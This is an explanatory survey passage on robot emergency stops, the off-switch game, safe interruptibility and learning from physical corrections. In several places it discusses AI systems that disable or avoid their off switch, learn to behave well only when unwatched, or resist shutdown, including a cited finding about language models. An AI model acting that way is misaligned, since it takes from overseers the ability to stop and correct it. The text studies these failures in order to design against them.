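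The regulation also restricts what a robot may learn from being corrected. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while it is learning. If workers keep pushing an arm to make it move faster, its software may learn to speed up, but only within the limits set in the manufacturer's risk assessment. If a warehouse retrains its robot in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and the change creates a hazard that calls for new guards or changes to the safety system, the warehouse legally becomes the robot's manufacturer and must assess it again.

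Neither law requires a robot to learn from a correction. Workers could push its arm away from the same shelf every day, and the robot would still be legal as long as it put nobody in danger.

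## The off-switch game and what learning does to a stop signal

Standards and laws on stop buttons assume that the machine will not interfere with the button. A robot that chooses its own actions to reach a goal might interfere, because it cannot reach the goal while it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot could do this without a survival instinct, if it calculates that staying on scores better.

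In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot does better by not disabling its off switch. The robot must be unsure what the person wants and treat a press of the switch as information about that.

### Act, switch off or wait

In the game, a robot is considering a single action. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot aims to get the best result for the person.

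Suppose a robot is about to clear a desk and cannot tell whether the papers on it are rubbish. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the papers being rubbish and 0.4 to their being the only copy of something important. Clearing them is worth +10 if they are rubbish and -20 if they are important. Acting therefore yields $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for the decision of a person who never makes mistakes, it clears the papers only if they are rubbish, which yields $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average.

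In general, waiting for an unerring person beats the better of the other two options by

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

The first term, here 6, is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching off. The second, here 8, is the harm it avoids by waiting instead of acting. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

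This works only if the press depends on $U$. If the robot's software models presses as random events, like power cuts, a press carries no information, and the robot can always do at least as well by acting or switching itself off.

### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer at a rate $e$, whether the papers are rubbish or not. Waiting then yields

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20\,e = 6 - 14e$$

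Waiting beats switching off only when $e$ is below about 0.43. At 0.5, the person's answer is no better than chance and waiting yields -1, so the robot should switch itself off without asking.

That failure is harmless, but a confident robot fails in a worse way. If the probability of rubbish is 0.95, acting yields 8.5 and waiting yields $9.5 - 10.5e$, so the robot should bypass anyone who errs more than about 9.5 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting for a person who never errs and loses $10e$ by waiting for anyone else.

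Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic person, who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure of the action's value and the person's decisions closely follow that value. The second is the loss from being overruled at random.

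A robot is sometimes right to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation also lets an overconfident robot ignore a competent adult.

Designers cannot solve this by making every robot extremely unsure. In the same paper's simulations, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the facts. More uncertain robots waited more readily but achieved less, especially when they had more actions to choose from. The model also leaves out the time the person spends supervising. Someone who has to approve every sheet of paper a robot clears from a desk may save no time by using it.

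### A robot with an error in its goals

People need an off switch most when the robot's software is faulty, and the fault may be in the part that decides whether to wait. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example based on a programming error. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A risky action is worth either 2 or -50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and computes 54 instead of -50.

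The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it calculates that even the worse case is better than the safe option. A faulty robot and a value of -50 occur together 5 per cent of the time, which contributes -2.5 to the average value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the robot. Adding an off switch that the robot can choose whether to obey does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should carry on.

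Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey a stop without evaluating it. The person can now order the safe action and stop any robot that does something else, which yields 0.9 on average. He argues that safety should depend on something like one small verified module rather than on a flawless model of human values.

Even this fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Rewarding it for shutting down makes robots without the fault shut down too. A subtler scheme gives the robot the reward it would have expected from continuing. That works if avoiding the switch would reduce the robot's reward, but even a slight benefit from avoiding it, such as a spare part the robot could reuse, gives the robot a reason to avoid it again.

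*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch game assumes a robot that is already trying to serve the person, which is an unsolved problem. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a robot might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The mathematics still holds, but these objections mean that designers can use the result as a goal and cannot rely on it as the final safeguard.

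### How obedient a robot should be

The same trade-off arises with orders other than "stop". In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who gives a series of orders and a robot that uses them to estimate what the person values. They proved that if the person sometimes errs and the robot's model is right, the robot can do better than one that follows every order, but only by sometimes disobeying.

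They then gave simulated robots incorrect models. Robots whose models lacked features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. In the cup and laptop example, an arm with no feature for distance from the laptop would treat an order to take the long way round as a mistake. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still outperformed blindly obedient ones.

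Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period. For the first ten orders, the robot obeys and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order were its only evidence. If it often would not have followed them, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, this helped the robots whose models lacked features and did not hurt the others in the long run. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

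The case for obedience is stronger for a stop than for most orders. If a factory arm stops unnecessarily, a few minutes of work are lost, but ignoring a necessary stop may crush someone's hand. The balance is less clear for a humanoid in mid-stride, which may fall if it stops suddenly.

### When the robot knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may do better by not waiting for the person, even if that person is perfectly rational.

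In their example, an AI assistant has code that deletes some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or the newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can judge only by the version. Their best rule is to refuse on 1.0 and allow on 2.0, which gives an average payoff of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. If the assistant instead runs older code at once and asks only about newer code, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. So it is best for both of them if the assistant bypasses the person on older code, even though neither is mistaken or hostile.

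If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues proved that partial measures can backfire, and that giving the person better information sometimes makes it optimal for the robot to defer less. This matters outside file deletion because a robot with cameras on every side will often have information that the person at the button lacks.

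*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of reward functions is enough to guarantee that an agent accepts correction in an adapted version of this game. The guarantee still depends on engineers building those rewards into a real system correctly, which Carey worried they might not do.

### How stops distort training

The off-switch game describes a robot that reasons about a press of its off switch before it happens. A robot can also learn to avoid stops without reasoning about them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. A stop usually cuts off the reward, so the program may learn to avoid whatever leads to stops.

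In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Counting only these rewards, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted the shutdowns to keep it dry without changing how much it valued the outdoor work.

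Orseau and Armstrong warn that the simple fix of switching off learning during a stop, which deletes the interrupted episodes, is likely to introduce its own bias. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) instead proposes deceiving the program during a stop so that it registers a world in which it is still working and earning rewards.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They first treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, as if the robot had chosen to stand still. Whether the stop distorts the training depends on the learning algorithm.

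#### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Because of the maximum, Q-learning values the new situation by the best action available there, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the value of the action the robot takes.

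In a simplified version of the warehouse, with $\gamma = 1$, sorting indoors is worth 0.6 and going outside earns nothing in itself. Outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0, but rain forces the robot to stand still half the time. Q-learning still values being outside at 1, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages 1 and 0 to get 0.5, so the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. After a stop, the update uses an action that the robot's own policy would have picked instead of the forced one.

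A real emergency stop can undo this advantage, because it cuts the power while the software may still be sending the command to carry the box. If the training log then records "carry box, reward 0", the estimate for carrying itself sinks to 0.5 and Q-learning keeps the robot indoors as well. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, also distinguishes between overriding an agent's action and holding the agent in place. To keep the advantage of Q-learning, engineers therefore have to record the stop as the action of standing still.

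In the same paper, Orseau and Armstrong wrote that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and are common in training walking robots, are not safely interruptible without modification. They left open whether all such methods can be easily fixed.

#### Two conditions that do not suit a real robot

The proof for Q-learning requires the robot to ignore some stops. If people always stopped it at the door, it would never learn what was outside, so the probability that a pressed button takes effect must start below 1 and rise towards 1. One schedule in the paper sets this probability at $1 - c/\log t$ after $t$ steps, where $c$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c = 1$, the robot would still ignore a pressed button at about one step in 14 after a million steps. A smaller constant makes this rarer, and if someone holds the button down, the robot may obey at the next step, but no one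 would certify such a button for a factory. It could work as a training signal, separate from the real emergency stop.

A robot that acts as though no stop will ever come also has no reason to prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. and that should finish or set aside its task beforehand. They suspect that getting a robot to prepare for such stops requires a completely different solution.

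### Stops as training data

The stop in the warehouse had nothing to do with the quality of the robot's work, but when someone stops a robot because it is behaving badly, the robot should learn from the stop. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) used stops this way in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*. Whenever the learner reaches a situation that a competent expert would rarely or never enter, the trial ends and the learner earns no further reward. It therefore spends less time exploring useless behaviour and learns faster.

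The risk is that the stops also rule out something useful. Ainsworth and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. If $h(s)$ is the probability that the expert enters situation $s$ during a trial, and a trial lasts $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, then

$$\text{loss compared with the expert} \le H \sum_{s\ \text{ruled out}} h(s)$$

Suppose a trial has 100 steps and the probabilities for the forbidden situations add up to 0.01. The best policy the learner can find then falls short of the expert by at most 1 point out of a possible 100. If the expert never enters those situations, there is no shortfall.

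The researchers tested the method on a simulated frozen lake, where a character has to reach a goal on slippery ground. They turned half of the positions into stops, choosing those an expert was least likely to visit. The character learned much faster, and the final result was only slightly worse. Ten expert runs were enough to decide where to put the stops.

In another simulation, a program had to balance a pendulum upright. It began by spinning the pendulum as fast as it could when there were no stops, but soon learned to keep the speed down when there were. A simulated two-legged "cheetah" trained without stops often flipped over and scooted along instead of running. Stops prevented this, and the policies trained with them ran consistently better.

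The stops in these experiments were automatic, not triggered by a person. In the pendulum and cheetah tests, they were simple upper and lower bounds on measurements such as speed. A human supervisor would be slower and less consistent. The method also relies on rewards that are never negative, which makes an early end the worst possible outcome. If a robot loses points for every second of work or unit of energy, a stop can reduce its losses, so it may learn to provoke one.

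How the learner should treat a press therefore depends on the reason for it. If someone stopped the robot because of rain, the learner should ignore the stop, but if the robot had flipped over, the stop should count heavily against what it just did. The button does not record the reason, so a person has to record it or the software has to guess it. Research on using stops as evidence against the robot's behavior continues, for instance in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026).

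### What an independent circuit leaves unsolved

The stop circuit on a factory arm uses relays and brakes to provide the hard override in Carey's example. Because it bypasses the policy, it works even if the robot is overconfident, has a sign error or has learned to avoid being stopped. A stop implemented only in software gives less protection. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites research in which some advanced language models resisted shutdown while a task was unfinished.

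The circuit also blocks some of the ways Carey describes for a robot to avoid being stopped. If losing the signal triggers a stop, a mobile robot cannot avoid a wireless stop by driving out of range. It could still drive out of sight. A policy that loses reward with every stop, and whose cameras detect people, might learn to work fast only when nobody is watching, so nobody would press the button even though it works. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping stops out of the reward, or by triggering them with sensors that do not depend on a person's attention.

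The circuit also doesn't give the person at the button any more information. In the file-deletion example, a person with a perfect switch would still refuse some good actions and allow some bad ones. With a robot arm, they might stop a harmless movement that looked alarming but miss a slow one towards someone behind a shelf.

A humanoid has the further difficulty of staying balanced while it stops. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains a separate policy to carry out the stop, using simulations in which a walking robot receives stop commands at random moments. A second component estimates whether stopping is still feasible from the robot's current state. The stop policy receives no information about the robot's task, so an error in the task software cannot reach it that way. But the stop itself now includes a learned policy, which raises the same certification problem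 as the learned detector in Digit 5.

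## Learning what a person wants from a push

Software that learns from emergency stops has to infer why someone pressed the button. A push provides more information, but under the usual impedance control the arm gives way and then returns to its plan without learning from the push. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that if someone pushes the arm, its plan was probably wrong, and so were the weights that produced it. They proposed that the software change the weights and carry out the rest of the task differently. Losey and colleagues later refined the method and tested it on more people.

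### From a push to new weights

The software first has to estimate which path the person had in mind. A push acts on the arm at one moment, so the software extends it along the rest of the path:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the planned path, written as a list of positions, and $\xi_H$ is the corrected path. $U_H$ contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else, and $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix $A$ links each position to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly instead of jumping at a single point. Suppose there are five positions between the start and the end. With one common choice of $A$, a push that moves the middle position by 9 centimetres moves its two neighbours by 6 and the outer two by 3, while the start and end stay fixed.

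The software then needs a model of how people choose their pushes. Write $\Phi(\xi)$ for the features of a path, added up along its length, and $\theta$ for their weights. The score of a path is then $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, and the model is

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R;\theta) \propto \exp\big(\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda\,\|\xi_H-\xi_R\|^2\big)$$

This resembles the formula that Jeon and colleagues use for choices in general, with an added penalty for effort. The penalty grows the further the person bends the path, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Because of the penalty, the model predicts that someone who wants to limit their effort will give a modest push in roughly the right direction, rather than drag the arm all the way to their ideal path.

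Computing this probability exactly would mean comparing the corrected path with every other path the person might have wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues use an approximation that compares it only with the planned path. They also assume that the right weights are probably close to the present ones. The best new weights are then those that maximise

$$\theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

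The effort penalty has disappeared because it does not depend on $\theta$. Setting the slope of the remaining expression to zero gives the update rule:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

The new weights equal the old weights plus a step size, $\alpha$, times the difference in features. If the corrected path is further from the laptop than the planned one, the weight on distance from the laptop goes up. A large step size lets the arm learn from one or two pushes, but it also means one clumsy push can throw the weights off more.

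Finally, the software plans a new path with the new weights, and the arm follows it while still giving way to further pushes. Losey and colleagues replan from the original start, not from where the person has pushed the arm. Otherwise the arm would never resist, and the person could not feel whether the robot's plan had changed.

New weights affect everything the arm does afterwards, so an arm that someone has pushed away from one obstacle will also keep clear of the next. Keeping the bent path without changing the weights would be simpler, but it changes the path only around the push. In a simulated laptop task, the learning robot avoided the laptop unaided after four corrections, while a robot that only kept the bent paths needed more corrections and more effort. The approximations also seem to make the results only slightly worse. In another simulation, Losey and colleagues measured regret,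 the score lost compared with the ideal path. It was 0.62 for their method and 0.55 for a more exact one that is too slow for a real arm.

### A push that changes two features

Suppose an arm carrying a cup scores a path by its length, its average height above the table and its average distance from a laptop. The weight on length is fixed, and the other two features run from 0 to 1. The arm begins with a weight of 0 on height and 0.5 on distance, so it keeps clear of the laptop but carries the cup too high. Someone pushes the arm down but, because they are reaching across the table, accidentally pulls it towards the laptop too. With a step size of 1, the update is as follows.

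| | Height above the table | Distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Corrected path | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Difference | -0.4 | -0.2 |
| Old weights | 0 | 0.5 |
| New weights if both change | -0.4 | 0.3 |
| New weights if only height changes | -0.4 | 0.5 |

The weight on height is now negative, so high paths score worse and the arm will carry the cup lower, as the person wanted. But the weight on distance has fallen too. Suppose a detour round the laptop adds 0.3 to the distance feature but loses 0.12 points for its extra length. At the old weight, the added distance gained 0.15 points, so the arm would take the detour. At the new weight, it gains only 0.09, so the arm will carry the cup over the keyboard. The person then has to push again to restore behaviour that was already correct.

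### One feature at a time

Losey and colleagues address this problem by assuming that each push is about a single feature. The software finds the feature that changed most and updates only its weight. In the example, height changed by 0.4 and distance by 0.2, so the software updates only the weight on height, and the arm still goes round the laptop. The person can correct another feature with the next push.

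The researchers tried this on a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. They had to correct the arm at an average of 5.24 time steps under the rule that changed every weight, and 3.56 under the rule that changed only one. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules performed equally well.

The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had lowered the cup by only 0.1 while pulling it 0.2 closer to the laptop, the software would have reduced the weight on distance and left the weight on height unchanged. Updating both weights would at least have moved the weight on height in the right direction. The rule is also slow when someone means to change two things with one diagonal push. It also depends on how the designer scales the features, because doubling every distance value would have produced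 a tie in the first example.

### Two studies with a real arm

Both user studies took place at the University of California, Berkeley, with a JACO2, a light seven-jointed arm made by Kinova. In the first, ten people corrected an arm that was using the wrong weights to carry a cup. Depending on the task, it tilted the cup, lifted it too high or passed over a laptop. Everyone did each task twice with the learning method and twice with ordinary impedance control. The researchers chose the goal and showed each participant the desired path beforehand, because otherwise they could not have measured how close the arm came to that path.

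With the learning arm, people used less force and spent less of the 15-second motion touching it, and the arm followed the desired path more closely. All three differences were highly significant. On a seven-point questionnaire, the average score for how well the robot understood what people wanted rose from 1.7 to 5.1, and for working together from 1.8 to 4.8. However, people did not find the learning arm more predictable. One participant thought that a hard enough push sometimes made it "fall into another mode".

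Part of this result was almost inevitable, since an arm that always returns to a bad plan needs constant pushing. The result is still useful because it shows that the robot could learn from ordinary pushes by people who had never used it. But the software had an easy task, with only one unknown weight to find in each case, and all the participants had technical backgrounds.

The second study compared the two update rules. Twelve people, eleven with technical backgrounds, corrected an arm whose features were path length, height above the table and cup angle. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other both the height and the angle were. The researchers told participants which rule the arm was using.

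When both features were wrong, updating one at a time produced final weights closer to the right ones than updating everything at once. When only the height was wrong, the arm that updated one feature at a time was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but learned the height significantly less well. A likely reason is the failure described above, in which a downward push also tilts the cup and the tilt is the larger change.

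In both tasks, changing one weight at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo what the arm had learned. It did not reduce how hard or how long they pushed. On this evidence, the one-feature rule is a better default for complicated tasks. A spoken word such as "lower" could identify which feature the person meant to change.

The studies do not establish how long a robot should keep what it learns from a push. The weights stay changed after the person lets go, so the arm finishes its current task differently. Bajcsy and colleagues did not test when the arm should apply the same weights to a new task. Someone who wants a full coffee cup kept low may not care how high the arm carries an empty one.

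### Several pushes with one purpose

The update rule treats each push as separate evidence. This goes wrong when a person can reach their goal only through a series of pushes, some of which temporarily make things worse. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) studied such a case in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong place on a table. A person wants to redirect them without stretching or squeezing the bag, but can move only one arm at a time, so the first push has to distort the bag a little and the second restores its shape. Software that uses only the first push infers that the person does not care about the bag.

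Li and colleagues score the whole series. If there have been $K$ pushes, the total is

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{K}\delta^{K-t}\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{K}\|a^t\|^2$$

The first part adds up the scores of the paths after each push, with $\delta$ giving earlier ones less weight. The second part subtracts the effort of the pushes $a^t$. The software then compares this total with $D^*(\theta)$, the best total that any series of $K$ pushes could have achieved with the same weights:

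$$P(\text{pushes}\mid\theta) \approx \exp\big(D(\theta)-D^*(\theta)\big)$$

Comparing the person's total with that of the best possible series solves the problem in the grocery bag example. Under weights that value the bag's shape, the person's total is imperfect, but so is the total for every other series that gets the bag to the right place. The person did about as well as anyone could have, so those weights remain likely.

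Nine people tried this with two real Franka Emika Panda arms, five times each. The software had to identify the right one of three sets of weights. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time using the whole series of pushes, 53 per cent using only the final path, and 31 per cent treating each push separately. Random guessing would have succeeded 33 per cent of the time, so treating the pushes separately was no better than chance in this task.

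The advantage depends on the task. Fifteen other people corrected simulated robots in a web browser. When there was only one robot, they could get its path nearly right, so the final path was about as informative as the whole series of corrections. The method also requires finding the best possible series, which is too slow to do while someone is pushing, so Li and colleagues calculated it in advance for a few candidate sets of weights. A household robot with ten features would have far more candidates.

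### Wishes for which the robot has no feature

Everything so far assumes the designer gave the robot the right features. Suppose an arm has a feature for height above the table but none for the angle of the cup. When someone twists the cup upright, the twist also moves it up or down slightly, and the software interprets that movement as a preference about height. In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), an arm with this problem learned false weights and began to oscillate. Roboticists call the problem hypothesis space misspecification, which means that the right answer is not among those the software can represent.

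Tracking uncertainty about the weights does not solve this, because no set of weights is right. Bobu and colleagues instead have the software estimate how reliable the person seems. This is the number $\beta$ in Jeon and colleagues' formula, and designers usually fix it in advance. If a person's behaviour looks almost random under every possible set of weights, the person is probably behaving sensibly and the software is missing a feature.

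The first example uses a demonstration, in which someone shows the arm the whole motion. The arm had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. A simulated person perfectly demonstrated keeping the cup away from their body, but the arm had no feature for that distance. The software spread probability almost evenly over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of $\beta$.

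A push has to be assessed faster, while the arm is moving. The software works out how the push changed the known features and then finds the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have changed them in the same way. If the actual push $u_H$ was much larger, most of the person's effort went into something the features do not measure. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u_H\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

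where $k$ is the number of independent directions in which the person can push. For a simplified example, let the only feature be height, let $k$ be 2 and let $\lambda$ be 0.01. Someone pushes with 10 newtons, mostly downwards, and a straight downward push of 9 newtons would have lowered the arm just as much. Then $\hat\beta = 2/(0.02\times 19) \approx 5.3$. If the same 10 newtons go mostly sideways, so that 3 newtons straight down would have had the same effect on height, $\hat\beta$ falls to $2/(0.02\times 91) \approx 1.1$.

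To interpret these numbers, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the features could explain. From these data the software estimates the probability $p$ that a new push is about a feature it knows. The update becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary rule, and when $p$ is 0, the push does not change the weights. In the tilted-cup example, the arm then moved smoothly and learned much less that was false, but it still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

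Bobu and colleagues suggest several ways a robot could respond to a push it cannot explain. If it is working with someone on a shared task, it could stop and ask what they meant, and if it is assisting them, it could dismiss the push and carry on. Dismissing the push looks risky, because Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks features should obey more. An arm under impedance control still gives way while the person pushes, but someone who wants a cup kept upright would have to hold it upright for the whole movement. Asking seems better wherever a short pause does no harm.

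The test also misses some cases. If someone pushes the arm away from their elbow and the laptop happens to be on the same side, distance from the laptop explains the push very well, so the software will be confident in the wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as the robot gets more features, since a large set can explain almost any single push. Only many different corrections would then reveal that a feature is missing.

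### Contact that nobody intended

The update rule also assumes, as Losey and colleagues state, that the person meant to touch the arm. Participants in these studies were all there to correct the robot, and none bumped or brushed against it by accident, so the studies don't show how often accidental contact would teach it something false.

The estimate of $\beta$ might help the software filter out some accidental pushes. A bump from the side is an inefficient way to change the cup's height, so the software would largely ignore it. But a bag dropped on the arm pushes it straight down, which is the most efficient way to lower its path, so the software could mistake the push for a correction. The designer could require a deliberate signal, such as holding a button on the arm while pushing, but this would make corrections less natural.

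### How the robot's record changes the corrections

If people correct a robot differently depending on how well it has been working, the same push can mean different things at different times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised an arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes in holes of the matching colour, and pushed it whenever they saw fit. For half of them, the arm planned to succeed in 75 per cent of the trials, and for the other half, in 25 per cent. An experimenter waited behind a curtain with an emergency stop within reach.

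The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Some people saw short, direct motions. Others saw legible motions, which exaggerate the direction of the goal so that an observer can guess it early. A third group saw motions that hid the goal. The participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but it followed a fixed programme.

Wang and colleagues found that people failed to correct only 2.8 per cent of the competent arm's failures, against 11.3 per cent of the weak arm's. They had expected people to trust the competent arm too much and miss its failures. People also corrected 9.8 per cent of the competent arm's successes, against 2 per cent of the weak arm's. With direct and legible motions, people stepped in earlier when the arm was competent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard than a poor one, which they give the benefit of the doubt.

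However, the published figures are inconsistent. The weak arm was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials, so a miss rate of 11.3 per cent means about five uncorrected failures, alongside about 16 uncorrected successes. Failures should then make up about a quarter of the trials that people left alone, but Wang and colleagues report 4.1 per cent. For the competent arm, the same calculation gives about 1 per cent, but they report 7.1. Swapping the two groups' labels would change the calculated shares to about 4 and 9 per cent, close to the reported ones. It would also reverse the finding, making it match what the researchers had expected. The study is still reasonable evidence that a robot's record affects how people correct it, but the direction of the effect needs checking against the raw data.

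A robot should be careful about treating a lack of correction as approval. Under the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, the robot avoids this problem by learning only from pushes, but some other methods count every uncorrected motion as a good one. Wang and colleagues argue that a missed correction harms such methods more than an unnecessary one, because an unnecessary push still guides the shape to the right hole, while a missed one leaves a failure labeled as a success.

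Legible motion made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether the arm would fail, possibly because each combination of competence and motion had only ten people. Corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, which gives some support to the effort penalty in the push model, which assumes that people trade precision against effort. But the correlation was weak, and it was weaker when the incompetent arm moved legibly than when it moved directly, so the software should not assume that a hard push is a careful one.

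Researchers are also beginning to use when people step in as evidence of what they want, as in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026). If that timing depends on how much people expect of the robot, such methods will have to account for the robot's past performance. The method of Losey and colleagues can't learn preferences about the timing of the robot's own motion, such as wanting the arm to slow down near a child. They say this would require a different way of inferring the path the person intended.

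### Reach and strength

To correct a robot by pushing it, a person has to be able to reach the arm and move it. The volunteers at Berkeley were aged 18 to 34, and Wang and colleagues accepted only people who could stand for up to an hour. Robots that fetch and carry at home would be most useful to people who might not be able to stand that long, but these experiments did not measure how well such people can correct an arm.

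The update rule could also put weaker people at a disadvantage. The path bends in proportion to the force of the push, so a push half as hard bends it half as far. For small pushes, this roughly halves the difference in features and therefore the change in the weights. The software would then treat a frail person's strong wish as a mild preference. Setting $\mu$ separately for each user would correct this, provided the robot can identify who is pushing.

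Another limit is that people find it hard to keep track of two arms at once, so Li and colleagues let them move only one at a time. A humanoid that carries a box while walking must manage two arms, two legs and its balance, so a push that improves the path of the box might make something else worse.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person could also correct a robot by changing its surroundings instead of pushing its arm, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these might be why the person dragged it. In their method, the robot repeats exactly the same motion while the person moves the laptop until the motion is acceptable. Only the laptop has moved, so its position must be what made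 the original motion unacceptable.

The method builds on an earlier one, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, which teaches a robot a feature it lacks. A person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network learns to assign values that fall from the start of each movement to the end. Ngui and colleagues move the object instead of the arm, and also give the network each object's identity and properties, such as whether it is open, fragile or hot.

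The test used a laptop that the arm should avoid and a nearby cup that it could ignore. When the training data came from moving the arm, every version of the network learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, and none connected the feature with the laptop. When the data came from moving the laptop, one version came close to the right answer. Two others also reacted to the laptop but kept the arm away from too large an area. The older method could not use the data because it lacked enough information about the scene.

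Changing the scene can also express wishes that no push can. For example, someone may want the robot to keep cups away from laptops, but the distance between a cup and a laptop may stay the same wherever the arm goes. But changing the scene cannot show that the arm should move more slowly or hold its elbow lower. Ngui and colleagues therefore present the two kinds of correction as complementary.

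The evidence so far covers only what a network can learn from clean data. Ngui and colleagues created all the movements themselves and have yet to run a user study. They designed the method for extended reality, in which a person wearing a headset moves virtual objects, so nobody has to lift anything heavy or hold a real cup over a computer. In an ordinary kitchen, the robot would have to detect the change with its cameras and replay its motion for the person to judge. It would also have to determine whether the person moved the laptop to correct the robot or to make room for lunch.

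## Guiding a robot by hand while its policy is being trained

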